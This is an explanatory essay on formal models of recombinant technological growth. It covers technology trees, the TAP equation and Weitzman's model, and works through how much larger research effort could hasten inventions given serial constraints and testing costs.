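# Recombinant growth and the adjacent possible: formal models of how technologies build on one another

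## What a technology tree is and what the models are asked

A technology tree is a network in which each technology points to the earlier ones it needs. Formally, it is a directed graph without cycles, meaning that no chain of links leads back to where it began. The usual name "tree" is slightly inaccurate because a technology usually builds on several earlier ones, while a branch grows out of only one larger branch.

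Economists, biologists and computer scientists have built formal models of how people explore such a network. Most of these models were first built to explain the past, but they also bear on how much sooner a given technology would arrive if research effort (the people, money or machine labour that goes into trying things out) rose ten-fold or a thousand-fold. How close the speed-up would come to ten-fold or a thousand-fold depends on how much of the work can be done at the same time and how much has to wait for earlier work to finish.

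### A printing press taken apart

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) begins with Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Each of these is a component, meaning an existing technology or idea that people can use to make another, and joining them is recombination. They are also the press's prerequisites, since Gutenberg could not have built it without them. Modern machines have far more components. Jones notes that the photolithography machines used to make semiconductors draw on 5,000 suppliers.

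A simplified ancestry of the printing press, with invented working times, is enough to define the main quantities. A town starts with four components: metalworking, ink, paper and the wine press. From metalworking, one team can develop type metal, an alloy that casts cleanly, in three years. Type metal leads to movable type, which takes a team another four years. Ordinary ink does not cling well to metal, so somebody must also develop an oilier ink, which takes two years. The printing press comes last, combining movable type, oily ink, paper and the wine press, and takes five years.

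The town can choose one or more of its four components in 15 ways (2⁴ − 1). A single component counts as a choice because an inventor can modify it without adding anything. Only two of the 15 choices produce a new technology in this tree, one giving type metal and the other oily ink. By the time the town has everything it needs for the press, it has seven components and 127 choices, only one of which gives the press. Once it has the press, it has 255 choices.

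The total work is 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 team-years, provided the teams know what to try. If they do not, they must also spend time on testing, which means turning a possible combination into a usable technology or rejecting it. At a month per test, ruling out the 126 wrong choices at the last stage would add 10.5 team-years, three-quarters as much as the useful work.

Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of prerequisites leading to a technology. The press has a depth of three because its longest chain is type metal, movable type and then the press itself. Oily ink is not on that chain, so a second team can develop it at the same time, and the press is finished in year 12 instead of year 14. A third team would have nothing to do unless several teams could split the work within a step. Perhaps they could, but no step can be shorter than the minimum step time, which is the shortest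 time one discovery takes even with unlimited effort. There is a minimum because metal has to cool, and type has to wear out before anyone can measure how long it lasts. If the minimum is one year, the press takes at least three years however many teams the town hires. Movable type has to wait for type metal regardless of the budget, and this kind of wait is called a serial constraint.

### All of the parents, or any one of them

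The press in the example needs every one of its parents, as do many real inventions. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) describes several. A laser requires highly reflective optical cavities, a medium pure enough to intensify the light, and a supply of light at specific wavelengths. An incandescent bulb requires all four of its parts: electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

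In other cases one parent is enough. A printer can print on paper or on vellum, and an olive press might have served as well as a wine press. Whether a technology needs all its parents or only one strongly affects when it can appear. If its three parents arrive in years 2, 5 and 9 and it needs all of them, it cannot appear before year 9, and extra effort on the first two does not make it appear sooner. If it needs only one, work on it can start in year 2. If four parents each independently have an even chance of existing by some date, the chance that all four exist is one in sixteen, while the chance that at least one exists is fifteen in sixteen.

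Real technologies mix the two patterns. The printing press needs something to print on and something to press with, and each need can be met in more than one way. Where a need has alternatives, only the depth of the shallowest workable route counts. A modeller who mistakes alternatives for requirements will overestimate the wait for a technology, because adding a requirement can only delay it, while adding an alternative can only hasten it.

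### An old idea

The view that invention is mostly recombination is older than the formal models. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held in *The Theory of Economic Development* that new combinations drive development. Teng, an economist at Yale, traces the idea to Schumpeter and adds the modern examples of programmers who build applications from reusable libraries and chemists who search for drugs by varying and recombining known structures. Patent records are consistent with this view. Youn and colleagues found that 77 percent of the patents granted in the United States between 1790 and 2010 carry at least two technology codes, which examiners use to classify what is new in an invention.

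In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the idea to explain why inventions were coming faster. According to the biographical entry *William Fielding Ogburn*, he assumed that mental ability stays nearly constant and attributed the increase to the growing stock of earlier inventions, which supplies the parts for new ones. His evidence was a long list of inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time, as one would expect if they had all been waiting for the same last component. In his book *Social Change*, according to Allport's 1924 review, Ogburn concluded that culture grows irregularly but roughly geometrically, and that a single invention can set off a spurt by making many later ones possible.

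Simultaneous invention is decent evidence that missing prerequisites hold inventions back. It also suggests that more effort may not speed up invention much. When three people invent the same device in the same year, two of them probably did not bring it forward by much.

According to Jones, the American economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, observed in 1993 that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set allow more distinct combinations than there are atoms in the universe. In an interview with PBS, Romer traced the Bronze Age to the idea of mixing two things and said that the possible mixtures of 100 elements outnumber the seconds since the Big Bang. A set of 100 elements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

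### Why a count gives no date

In *Economic Growth*, Romer calculates how long it would take to test every recipe that combines four of about a hundred elements. He counts 94 million possible selections and allows about 3,500 sets of proportions for each, which gives 330 billion recipes. Laboratories that tested 1,000 a day would need nearly a million years.

The figure is too high because 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 counts the same four elements once for each of their 24 possible orders. Correcting for this gives about 3.9 million distinct choices, 13.5 billion recipes and 37,000 years of testing. Romer's point still holds, and he left out temperature, pressure and mixtures of more than four elements, all of which would raise the number again. Ten times as many laboratories would finish in 3,700 years, and a thousand times as many in 37. The naive answer, that time falls in proportion to effort,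 is exactly right here because no recipe has to be tested before another, so chemists could in principle test them all at once.

Most technologies in a technology tree cannot be built until others exist. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, give the example of the Space Shuttle, which could not arise before the development of rocketry. No number of extra engineers in 1800 could have made it something to test next. A count of the combinations people could try, now or eventually, leaves out the order in which they become available, and that order limits how early a technology can arrive.

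Counting combinations also leaves out their value. Jones reports secondhand that when Romer presented his calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof granted that the number of combinations was huge and then asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" The objection is serious. Youn and colleagues compared the combinations of technology codes that appear in patents with those that could appear, and found that inventors had realised only a small subset. One reason they suggest is that nobody wants some combinations, such as an espresso-making toothbrush. If one combination in a million is any good, a larger count mostly means more useless combinations. Somebody has to test those too, and Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, located the ultimate limit to growth in the work of processing potential ideas.

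### Four kinds of growth

The models differ most visibly in how the number of technologies rises over time. Four number sequences cover nearly all the cases. Each begins with 10 technologies and reaches 12 after one step.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Faster still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.4 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 17.3 | 20 | 2,068 |
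| 4 | 18 | 20.7 | 30 | a number with 620 digits |
| 5 | 20 | 24.9 | 60 | too long to describe this way |
| 6 | 22 | 29.9 | infinite | |

In linear growth, inventors add two technologies per step, however many already exist. In exponential growth, each existing technology gives rise to new ones at the same rate, here 20 percent per step, so the doubling time stays constant at a little under four steps. This is Ogburn's geometrical growth. Small differences in the rate lead to enormous differences in the total, as Romer shows with an investment banker who asks for a penny that doubles on each square of a chessboard. The last square used holds $21.5 million if only the white squares count, and about $92 million billion if all 64 do.

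Growth is hyperbolic if new technologies come from pairs of existing ones. Twice as many technologies make about four times as many pairs, so the growth rate itself rises with the stock. In the table, which follows the curve 60/(6 − t), the first doubling takes three steps, the second one and a half, and the third three quarters. All the doublings that will ever happen fit within six steps. This is called blow-up, which means that the continuous form of a model reaches infinity at a finite date, as exponential growth never does. Steel and colleagues make the same distinction for random processes, where the number of items can tend to infinity without exploding if the birth rate is only proportional to that number.

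In the last column, one in every 512 possible subsets of the stock, of any size, becomes a new technology at each step. Each additional component doubles the number of subsets, which explains the jump from 20 to 2,068. Every entry is still finite because new technologies can't be combined until the next step. If they could be combined as soon as they appeared, the same rule would reach infinity about seven tenths of the way through the first step. A minimum step time therefore keeps the numbers finite, but it doesn't make them plausible.

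Steel and colleagues give a rough count of human tools that can be compared with these columns: perhaps a dozen kinds 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnon people (50,000 to 15,000 years ago), perhaps thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and billions today. On these figures, the doubling time fell from roughly half a million years to about 250, which is faster than exponential growth. But the count is very loose, since the billions must include product varieties that nobody could have counted for the Stone Age, so it is a poor basis for choosing between the last two columns.

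### Model, record, effort

Romer's 1990 growth model shows why it is risky to move too quickly from a formula to a forecast. In the model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to research effort, so ten times as many researchers would raise growth from 2 percent a year to 20 percent, and knowledge would double in three and a half years instead of 35. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains that the evidence contradicts this, because research effort has grown exponentially while productivity growth has stayed fairly stable. On the typical estimate he cites, the growth obtained per unit of effort halves every 12 years.

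The formula can be corrected by making each proportional improvement harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With the value Jones cites for the whole economy, every doubling of knowledge takes eight times as much research as the one before. If growth again starts at 2 percent a year and research effort stays constant, the first doubling now takes about 117 years and the next more than 900. With ten times the effort, they take about 12 and 93 years. The historical check therefore changes the dates enormously, but ten times the effort still brings any given level of knowledge in a tenth of the time, because neither version of the formula contains a step that has to wait for another.

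The modeller therefore starts by building a model that includes what a bare count leaves out: the cost of testing, differences in value, prerequisites, and the forgetting of what people once knew. The modeller then runs it at past levels of research effort, compares the results with patents, productivity figures and counts of new chemical compounds, and discards or repairs whatever doesn't fit. Raising the effort ten-fold or a thousand-fold is worthwhile only after these steps. Even a model that fits the past well must be used with care here, because research effort has never jumped a thousand-fold at once.

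## Counting possible inventions: the adjacent possible and the TAP equation

Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, set out the idea of the adjacent possible in his book *Investigations* (2000), beginning with chemistry. There, the adjacent possible contains every kind of molecule that does not exist yet but that a single reaction among existing molecules could make. Once such a reaction happens, the new molecule can also react, so some molecules that were two steps away are now one step away. Kauffman applied the same idea to species and to goods. For technologies, the adjacent possible is everything that people can make in one step from what they already have.

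Writers do not always keep to the one-step condition. Steel and colleagues place the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when the American engineer Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry. Under the strict definition it was well outside it, because the Shuttle also needed digital computers, which nobody had built. The looser usage is a problem for any estimate of speed because it leaves out the intermediate steps, each of which takes time.

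### Possibilities that nobody can list

In his later books, Kauffman argues that nobody can list the contents of the adjacent possible in advance. One of his examples in *Reinventing the Sacred* (2008) is the swim bladder, an air-filled sac that keeps a fish at a steady depth. On his account, it evolved from the lungs of earlier fish, and even a biologist who knew everything about those lungs could not have listed every use they might later acquire. *Humanity in a Creative Universe* (2016) makes the same point with a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or prop up a window. No procedure can generate a complete list of its uses. Kauffman concludes that nobody can assign probabilities to possible outcomes without a list of them.

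That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the equation he later helped to write, which gives each combination a fixed probability of success. The conflict is only partial, because the equation counts combinations of parts, which anyone can do, and leaves open what each combination is good for. But if nobody can draw a fair sample of the possibilities, modellers can't measure the success rates beforehand and have to adjust them until the output looks right.

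### The equation term by term

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into an equation for the number of goods over time. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, use this form, which adds losses:

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i), with i running from 2 to M(t)

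M(t) is the number of items at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that disappears in each step through extinction or obsolescence. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of the M(t) items; for example, C(4, 2) = 6. The success rate αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that yields a new item in one step. It usually falls as i rises, because joining many things is harder than joining two. The sum adds up the new items from pairs, triples and so on, up to the single combination of all M(t) items.

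The town's four components can form six pairs, four triples and one set of four, or 11 combinations. (The earlier count of 15 included changes to a single component. Some versions of the equation count these too, by starting the sum at i = 1.) If one in ten combinations of each size succeeds per step, the town gains 1.1 items. If it also loses 5 percent of its original four items, or 0.2, it ends the step with 4.9. The formula allows fractions of an item, though they have no literal meaning.

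The success rates are a crude answer to Akerlof's question about chicken ice cream. Even if most combinations are worthless, the number of good ones grows as fast as the total, as long as a fixed share of them is good.

### Why the count blows up

If the process starts with two items, A and B, every combination succeeds (α = 1) and nothing disappears (μ = 0), then the first step adds only AB, for a total of three items. Three items have four combinations, which brings the total to seven. Seven items have 120 combinations, which brings the total to 127. The next step brings it to about 10³⁸, and the total after that has more than 10³⁷ digits.

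Some of these items are duplicates, because at the second step the equation counts the pair of A and B again even though AB already exists. When Cortês and colleagues subtract the repeats, the sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, so double counting does not cause the explosion.

This happens because each new item at least doubles the number of combinations. When the stock gains an item X, every old combination remains available, and adding X to each one makes another. X can also be paired with each single old item. If α is the same for combinations of every size, the rate of invention also at least doubles, and the wait for the next item falls by at least half.

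With two items and α = 0.01, there is one combination with a 1 percent yield, so the first new item takes about 100 steps. The next takes at most 50, the one after that at most 25, and 100 + 50 + 25 + … never exceeds 200, so blow-up should come within 200 steps. The actual run takes 85, partly because the number of combinations grows faster than doubling at first (1, 4, 11, 26) and partly because the formula lets fractions of an item contribute before the item is complete. The stepwise equation never reaches infinity, so Cortês and colleagues count a run as having blown up when it passes ten billion items.

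### Harder combinations, losses and small improvements

Constant success rates are unrealistic, so Cortês and colleagues also try αᵢ = α/aⁱ⁻¹, in which each extra component divides the success rate by the constant a. They call this a power law, though the decline is geometric. Growth still blows up, but the time it takes rises roughly in proportion to a. Starting from two items with α = 1, blow-up takes 18 steps if a is 10, 144 if a is 100 and 1,392 if a is 1,000.

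But it comes for a different reason. When a is large, nearly all the early inventions are pairs, and one more item adds only modestly to the number of pairs. Going from 10 items to 11 raises it from 45 to 55, or 22 percent. A continuous calculation with pairs alone gives a wait of 1,386 steps for a = 1,000, almost the same as the full equation. So growth during the long wait is close to ordinary hyperbolic growth, and the enormous number of larger combinations matters only at the very end.

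At the critical loss rate, items disappear exactly as fast as inventors add them. For two items and α = 0.01, that rate is 0.005 per step, because 0.5 percent of two items is 0.01 of an item, the same as the gain. The stock dwindles to nothing if the loss rate is higher, but if it is lower, growth soon makes the losses negligible. Cortês and colleagues find that blow-up takes 94 steps at a loss rate of 0.001, 167 at 0.004, and only 686 at 0.004999, just below the critical rate.

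Many new things are improvements to one existing thing. Cortês and colleagues give the example of dogs, which evolve through mutation and breeding with other dogs, not by merging their genome with that of an unrelated species. Their two-scale version of the TAP equation therefore adds a separate term, α₁M(t), for improvements to single items. In their example, α₁ is 0.01, while α, the rate for all larger combinations, is one in a million. The stock grows by 1 percent per step until it reaches about 17 items around step 210, and then grows explosively.

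The exponential phase shows almost no sign of the coming explosion. At ten items, some 50 steps before the end, combinations still supply only about 1 percent of new items, and a curve fitted to the data at that point would show steady exponential growth. The same data would also fit a model in which no explosion ever comes, so smooth exponential growth is not evidence for the two-scale version.

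### Explosion or extinction by chance

Steel and colleagues replace the fixed steps with chance events. At any moment, each subset of the stock may produce a new item, and each item may disappear, with set probabilities per unit of time. Without losses, the average time to explosion is the sum of the average waits for each successive item. In their example, the stock starts with ten items, and the success rates are 0.01 for single items, 0.0001 for pairs and so on down. The average time to explosion is about 242, with a standard deviation of 12. The first new item takes almost ten units of time, and the stock reaches 100 items after about four-fifths of the total time.

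Steel and colleagues prove that when items can be lost, the process always either explodes or dies out, and that both outcomes have positive probability. In ten simulation runs with a loss rate of 0.01, seven exploded and three died out. Until a run reached about 100 items, either outcome was still possible.

More effort could reduce the chance of extinction, an effect that a deterministic equation can't show. Steel and colleagues derive an upper limit on that chance, which depends on the ratio of the loss rate to the success rate, raised to the power of the starting stock. If every success rate doubled in this example, the limit would be (1/2)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. So doubling the effort of a small, fragile group of inventors might do more to ensure that the date arrives at all than to bring it forward.

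### Two thousand years of world output

Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution without the special causes that economists and historians have proposed, such as the Protestant ethic and England's constitutional settlement of 1688. They argue that people have always tinkered with what was at hand, and that the same low success rate that produced millennia of near-stagnation was bound to produce a takeoff eventually. Before the takeoff, extra output mostly supported a larger population. Afterwards, output grew faster than population, so incomes rose.

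To test this, they use the number of goods, M, as the measure of technology in a standard economic model. Yearly world output equals M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of capital and L is the population. People save a quarter of output to build capital, and 6 percent of capital wears out each period. In the TAP part of the model, a combination of i goods succeeds at rate P/(6i)², with P about 0.0006, and no invention combines more than four goods. Simulations that start with 50 or 88 kinds of goods in AD 1 follow estimated world output reasonably well up to 2015.

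The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Koppl and colleagues use historical estimates of population, which rise from 170 million in AD 1 to more than 7 billion, instead of simulating it. In their model, once capital has adjusted, doubling the population doubles output. A large part of the upward bend in total output therefore comes from the population data, although income per person also bends upward and still needs an explanation.

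Readers also can't reproduce the historical curve from the published parameters. Starting from 50 goods, they yield about 0.28 of a new good in the first step, and growth becomes explosive after about 60 steps. Starting from 88 goods, that takes about a dozen steps. Each step would have to last decades for the slow phase to cover most of two thousand years, but the 6 percent depreciation rate is typical for a single year. Perhaps the printed values are rounded or incomplete.

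There is also no real count of goods to compare with M. One of the modellers concedes in *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (ProSocial World, 2025) that nobody can know how many technologies existed at a given time in the past. World output serves as an imperfect substitute, since a country can grow richer by making more of the same thing.

### From combinations to hyperbolas

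Researchers had long noticed that some historical series follow a hyperbola, rising in inverse proportion to the time left before a fixed date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives such curves from the TAP equation by letting the time step shrink to zero.

When success rates are constant, this follows from simple arithmetic. If each wait is half the one before (100 years, then 50, then 25), the remaining waits always add up to the length of the one that has just ended, so the current rate of invention is inversely proportional to the time left. Bellina and colleagues fit a version with falling success rates to a list of 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet. An earlier fit to that list had put the rate of new milestones at about 2.05 divided by the number of years left until 2029. However, people chose the milestones, and they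 may well remember recent events in finer detail than ancient ones.

For world population, Bellina and colleagues keep only the pairs, so growth is proportional to the square of the population, and the population follows a hyperbola. Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors had already fitted a hyperbola to world population in a 1960 article in *Science*, and their fitted curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Koppl and colleagues point out that population growth began to slow within about a decade of that article. For world output, Bellina and colleagues make growth proportional to output times population, which gives the square of a hyperbola. For patents, whose number has grown only exponentially, they replace time with the number of technology codes in use.

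The derivation shows that combinatorial growth can produce hyperbolas. It is much weaker evidence that combination produced these ones, because each series has its own version of the equation. The population version is particularly odd. Births need two parents, but growth proportional to the number of possible pairs implies that each person has more surviving children simply because more people exist. Better technology might cause that, but this version doesn't include technology.

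Bellina and colleagues are sceptical of the dates at which the curves become infinite. The stepwise equation has no such date, and the estimated dates change as new data come in. By their account, a forecaster in Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one in Napoleon's time 30 years ahead. They add that the model can't predict a slowdown because it contains no limits on growth.

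### The charge of curve-fitting

In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) makes the most detailed case against the historical fit. He criticizes *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023), a short book that extends the 2018 model. He argues that the modellers chose P and the success rates to produce the right curve, without measurements to support them. He objects in particular to the limit of four goods per invention. Even a pencil has five basic parts: wood, paint, graphite, a brass ferrule and an eraser.

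The pencil is a poor counterexample because the limit applies only to what inventors combine in one step. A maker could join the graphite to the wood first and add the rest later. But Diamond is right to be suspicious of the limit. Steel and colleagues also use it, and it has little effect in their simulation, lengthening the average wait from about 242 to about 250, because their success rates fall a hundred-fold with each added component. In the historical fit, the rates fall far more slowly. Without the limit, the same formula applied to 50 goods would give about 30 million new goods in the first step. The two thousand years of slow growth in that fit therefore depend on a limit that nobody has justified on other grounds.

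According to Diamond, the modellers reply that a good fit from such sparse assumptions is a strength. That reply would carry more weight if they had fixed the assumptions before they saw the curve. A better reply is that the model also fits data other than output. ProSocial World's article describes a test on several million American patents filed between 1835 and 2010. The researchers counted each patent's descendants, meaning the later patents that cite it directly or through a chain of citations. The counts follow a power law, in which a few patents have very many descendants and most have few, with a steepness of 1.30. Simulations of the TAP equation gave values between 1.10 and 1.35, depending on the parameters. This adds only a little independent support, because many other models of growing networks also produce power laws.

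Diamond's other main objection is that the model leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. With fixed success rates, no one's choices can change the outcome, so the model can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Koppl and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in 2018 when they discussed predation, which they illustrate with a Roman story about an emperor who kills the inventor of unbreakable glass to protect the price of gold. They say that predation lowers P, but that even a very low P leads to takeoff with probability one.

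This defence is weak. If nothing else changes, halving P doubles the length of the slow phase, so a takeoff that took two thousand years would take four thousand. Bad institutions could therefore delay an inevitable takeoff by two millennia, which most people would count as a large effect. The claim that takeoff has probability one also depends on societies never losing goods faster than they add them. When Steel and colleagues allowed for losses, three runs in ten ended in extinction.

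Diamond quotes Kauffman as saying in a 2023 talk that every new thing halves the wait for the next one, which is true only when success rates are constant. In the version of the model fitted to world output, going from 50 goods to 51 shortens the wait by about 7 percent.

### Checking for rediscoveries

The TAP equation counts the output of every successful combination as new, even if somebody has already made the same thing another way. Villani and Serra (2023), in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, test whether growth is still explosive when a computer discards the duplicates. Their technologies are strings made up of the letters A and B. A new string can come from joining two strings, as A and BB give ABB, or from cutting one in two. There are often several ways to make the same string. For example, BBA can come from joining B and BA or from cutting ABBA.

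Their simulation starts with all 14 strings of up to three letters and adds a string to the count only if it has never appeared before. To tell explosive growth from exponential growth in a finite run, they transform the count so that an exponential curve would level off and an explosive one would keep rising. The transformed count kept rising, and it also did so in a variant where strings that had formed more often were more likely to take part in the next event.

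This largely answers the worry about repeats for a model like this one, but strings are an easy case. They can grow without limit, so there is always plenty of room for new ones, and any two can be joined successfully. Neither condition holds for real inventors. When Villani and Serra changed the model so that each event used up the strings that went into it, as in a chemical reactor, the number of kinds rose and then levelled off. The first version is the better analogy for ideas, because knowledge is not used up, though the materials and people needed to try ideas out are limited.

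### What a multiplier on effort does

The TAP equation has no term for research effort. The closest is the success rate α, so one can treat effort as a multiplier on it, with a hundred times as many people trying things out producing a hundred times as many successes per step. This is an interpretation, since Cortês and colleagues describe the success rates only in terms of efficiency and difficulty. Applying it to their published blow-up times for two starting items and no losses gives the following results. The last column shows how long the process would take if new items could combine the moment they appeared.

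| α | Relative effort | Published steps to blow-up | Steps without a minimum step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.8 |

The first hundred-fold increase in effort makes the process 92 times as fast, but the second makes it only 17 times as fast. (The published figure of 5 steps seems to include the starting point, since the sequence 2, 3, 7, 127, 10³⁸ passes ten billion at its fourth step. Using 4 instead would make the second speedup 21-fold.) In the last column, a hundred times the effort always cuts the time to a hundredth.

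The whole difference comes from the time step, which sets a minimum time for each round of invention and so forces technologies that build on one another to appear in sequence. At α = 1 every combination already succeeds, so more effort has no effect, and each step adds one level of depth to the technology tree. The printing press, with a depth of three, could appear at step 3 if single components can be modified, while a technology with a depth of 50 could not appear before step 50.

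Effort also has less effect if it goes only into combining. In the two-scale example, making combinations a hundred times as productive, while improvements to single items continue at 1 percent per step, moves the explosion from about step 210 to about step 160. By then the number of combinations is growing so quickly that the hundredfold increase saves only the time the stock takes to grow from 10 items to 17.

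A constant α inflates all these figures because it means that inventors try the same share of combinations however many there are. In the step from 127 items to 10³⁸, they would have to complete 10³⁸ successful projects at once. Cortês and colleagues suggest limiting growth by the number of inventors but leave this to future work. Weitzman's model of recombinant growth, which is older than the TAP equation, includes a cost for each test.

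The length of the time step is also a free choice. Cortês and colleagues note that, until shortly before blow-up, lowering α has the same effect as measuring time in shorter steps. A model with yearly steps and one with monthly steps and a twelfth of the success rate would grow almost identically for thousands of years. But if every combination succeeded, the yearly model would pass ten billion items in four years and the monthly one in four months. Data from a long period of slow growth can't be used to tell the two models apart, so estimating how far extra effort could shorten the wait for rapid growth requires another way to find the minimum step time, such as measuring how long individual discoveries take.

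## Adding the cost of testing: Weitzman's recombinant growth

In the American economist Martin Weitzman's model of recombinant growth, possible combinations still multiply explosively, but people have to spend part of their output to find out whether each one works. This cost prevents the impossible numbers of simultaneous projects that the TAP equation produces.

Weitzman compared invention to plant breeding at an agricultural research station, which crosses the varieties it already has to develop better ones. Crossing two plants is easy, but the station then has to grow the offspring to see whether they are any good. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* repeats another of his examples, Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials before he found one that worked, and the bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

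Kauffman had published a similar model in 1993, in which new products come from combining old ones. According to *The Network Structure of Economic Output* (2011), Kauffman wanted to explain why the variety of products has increased over history, while Weitzman wanted to explain why economic growth does not keep accelerating.

### Seed ideas

The stock of useful ideas at time t is A(t). These ideas can form C₂(A) = A(A − 1)/2 pairs, and a newly possible pair that nobody has tested is a seed idea. If the stock grows from four ideas to six, the number of pairs grows from 6 to 15, so there are nine seed ideas. Eight of them join a new idea to an old one, and the ninth joins the two new ideas to each other. In the notation of Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, the number of seed ideas is

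H(t) = C₂(A(t)) − C₂(A(t−1))

People devote a share s of their output Y to testing, so each seed idea receives sY/H. The probability that it turns into a useful idea is π(sY/H), and the stock grows by

A(t+1) − A(t) = H · π(sY/H)

The success probability π is zero if nobody spends anything. It rises with spending per seed, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and π may level off far below one because some combinations are worthless at any budget.

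Each pair is tested only once, unlike in the TAP equation, but growth can still be explosive. Privileggi notes in his summary of Weitzman's proof that the growth rate of the stock could keep rising if testing were free and π were constant.

### A hundred ideas at a million dollars a test

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 ideas, of which 1 percent of pairs are viable. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, and testing them all yields 49 new ideas, rounding down. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, but inventors have already tested 4,950 of those, which leaves 6,076 to test. These yield 61 more ideas, for a total of 210. The table continues the calculation, rounding to the nearest idea.

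| Period | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas if inventors test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 2 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 3 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 4 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 1.7 million | 16,950 |
| 6 | 18,889 | 177 million | 1.8 million |

Rounding down every time gives the essay's own figures of 1.6 million pairs in period 5 and 153 million in period 6.

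The essay then supposes that each test costs $1 million. The United States produced $21 trillion of output in 2020, so it could pay for at most 21 million tests a year. Testing every pair would cost about 8 percent of that output in period 5 and more than eight times that output in period 6. From then on, the amount of effort limits growth, rather than the number of ideas.

With 21 million tests, inventors get through 12 percent of the pairs in period 6 and find 210,000 new ideas. Ten times as many tests would be enough to test every pair in period 6, but the stock would then be about 1.78 million ideas, and period 7 would begin with 1.6 trillion untested pairs. Ten times the original number of tests would cover about one in 7,600 of those pairs, and a thousand times would cover little more than 1 percent. Testing them all would take about 76,000 times the original number and would delay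 the testing bottleneck by only one more period.

The extra effort is still useful. If the budget stays fixed at one of three levels from the start, the stock reaches 100 million ideas after the following number of periods.

| Tests per period | Periods needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 483 | 1 |
| 210 million | 54 | 9 |
| 21 billion | 8 | 60 |

Periods 0 to 5 take the same time in all three cases because 21 million tests a period are already more than inventors can use. Even with unlimited testing, reaching 100 million ideas takes at least eight periods. Ten times the effort cuts the total time almost tenfold because the slow case spends nearly all its time in the effort-limited phase. A thousand times the effort shortens that phase so much that the six early periods make up most of the remaining time.

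The essay presents the early phase as a fair match for the long run of history, and the later phase as an explanation of the steady growth in income per person over the past century. The first claim is doubtful because it requires poor societies, whose people spent most of their time growing food, to have tested nearly every combination available to them. If they tested only a few, the effort available for testing limited their growth too, and something else, such as a rising population, must explain the acceleration.

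### Why the number of seeds drops out

In the essay's version, a test costs a fixed amount and establishes whether the idea works. In Weitzman's model, the probability of success can also rise smoothly with spending. An invented example shows how this affects the cost of an idea. Let x be the spending per seed idea in millions of dollars, and let π(x) = 0.01 · x/(1 + x). A seed that receives $1 million has a 0.5 percent chance of success, and no amount of money raises the chance above 1 percent. The next table shows the results of spreading a fixed budget of $1 billion over more and more seeds.

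| Seed ideas | Spending per seed | New ideas | Cost per new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | 5.0 | $200 million |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 9.1 | $110 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 9.9 | $101 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 10.0 | $100 million |

A thousand times as many seeds only doubles the yield. When x is tiny, the curve π(x) is almost a straight line through zero with slope π′(0), so π(sY/H) is close to π′(0) · sY/H. Multiplying by H to get the number of new ideas gives

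H · π′(0) · sY/H = π′(0) · sY

and H cancels. The number of new ideas now depends only on the budget and on π′(0), the productivity of the first dollar spent on a seed. The cost of an idea settles at 1/π′(0), which is $100 million in this example.

Increasing the budget has a similarly limited effect when seeds are scarce. With 1,000 seeds, raising the budget from $1 billion to $10 billion increases the yield from 5 ideas to 9.1, and $100 billion increases it to 9.9. The yield can never exceed 10, because only 1 percent of the seeds are good. Doubling both the seeds and the budget always doubles the yield.

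Seeds become abundant in any economy that keeps growing. If the stock of ideas doubles, the number of pairs roughly quadruples, while output grows at most in proportion to the ideas and capital that produce it. Spending per seed therefore falls towards zero, and the cost of an idea approaches its minimum.

### The long-run growth rate

In Weitzman's model, the testing budget grows because new ideas raise output and people spend a constant share of output on testing. The essay compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, in which each animal has the same number of young. A fixed budget would instead yield a fixed number of new ideas per period, so the stock of ideas would grow linearly.

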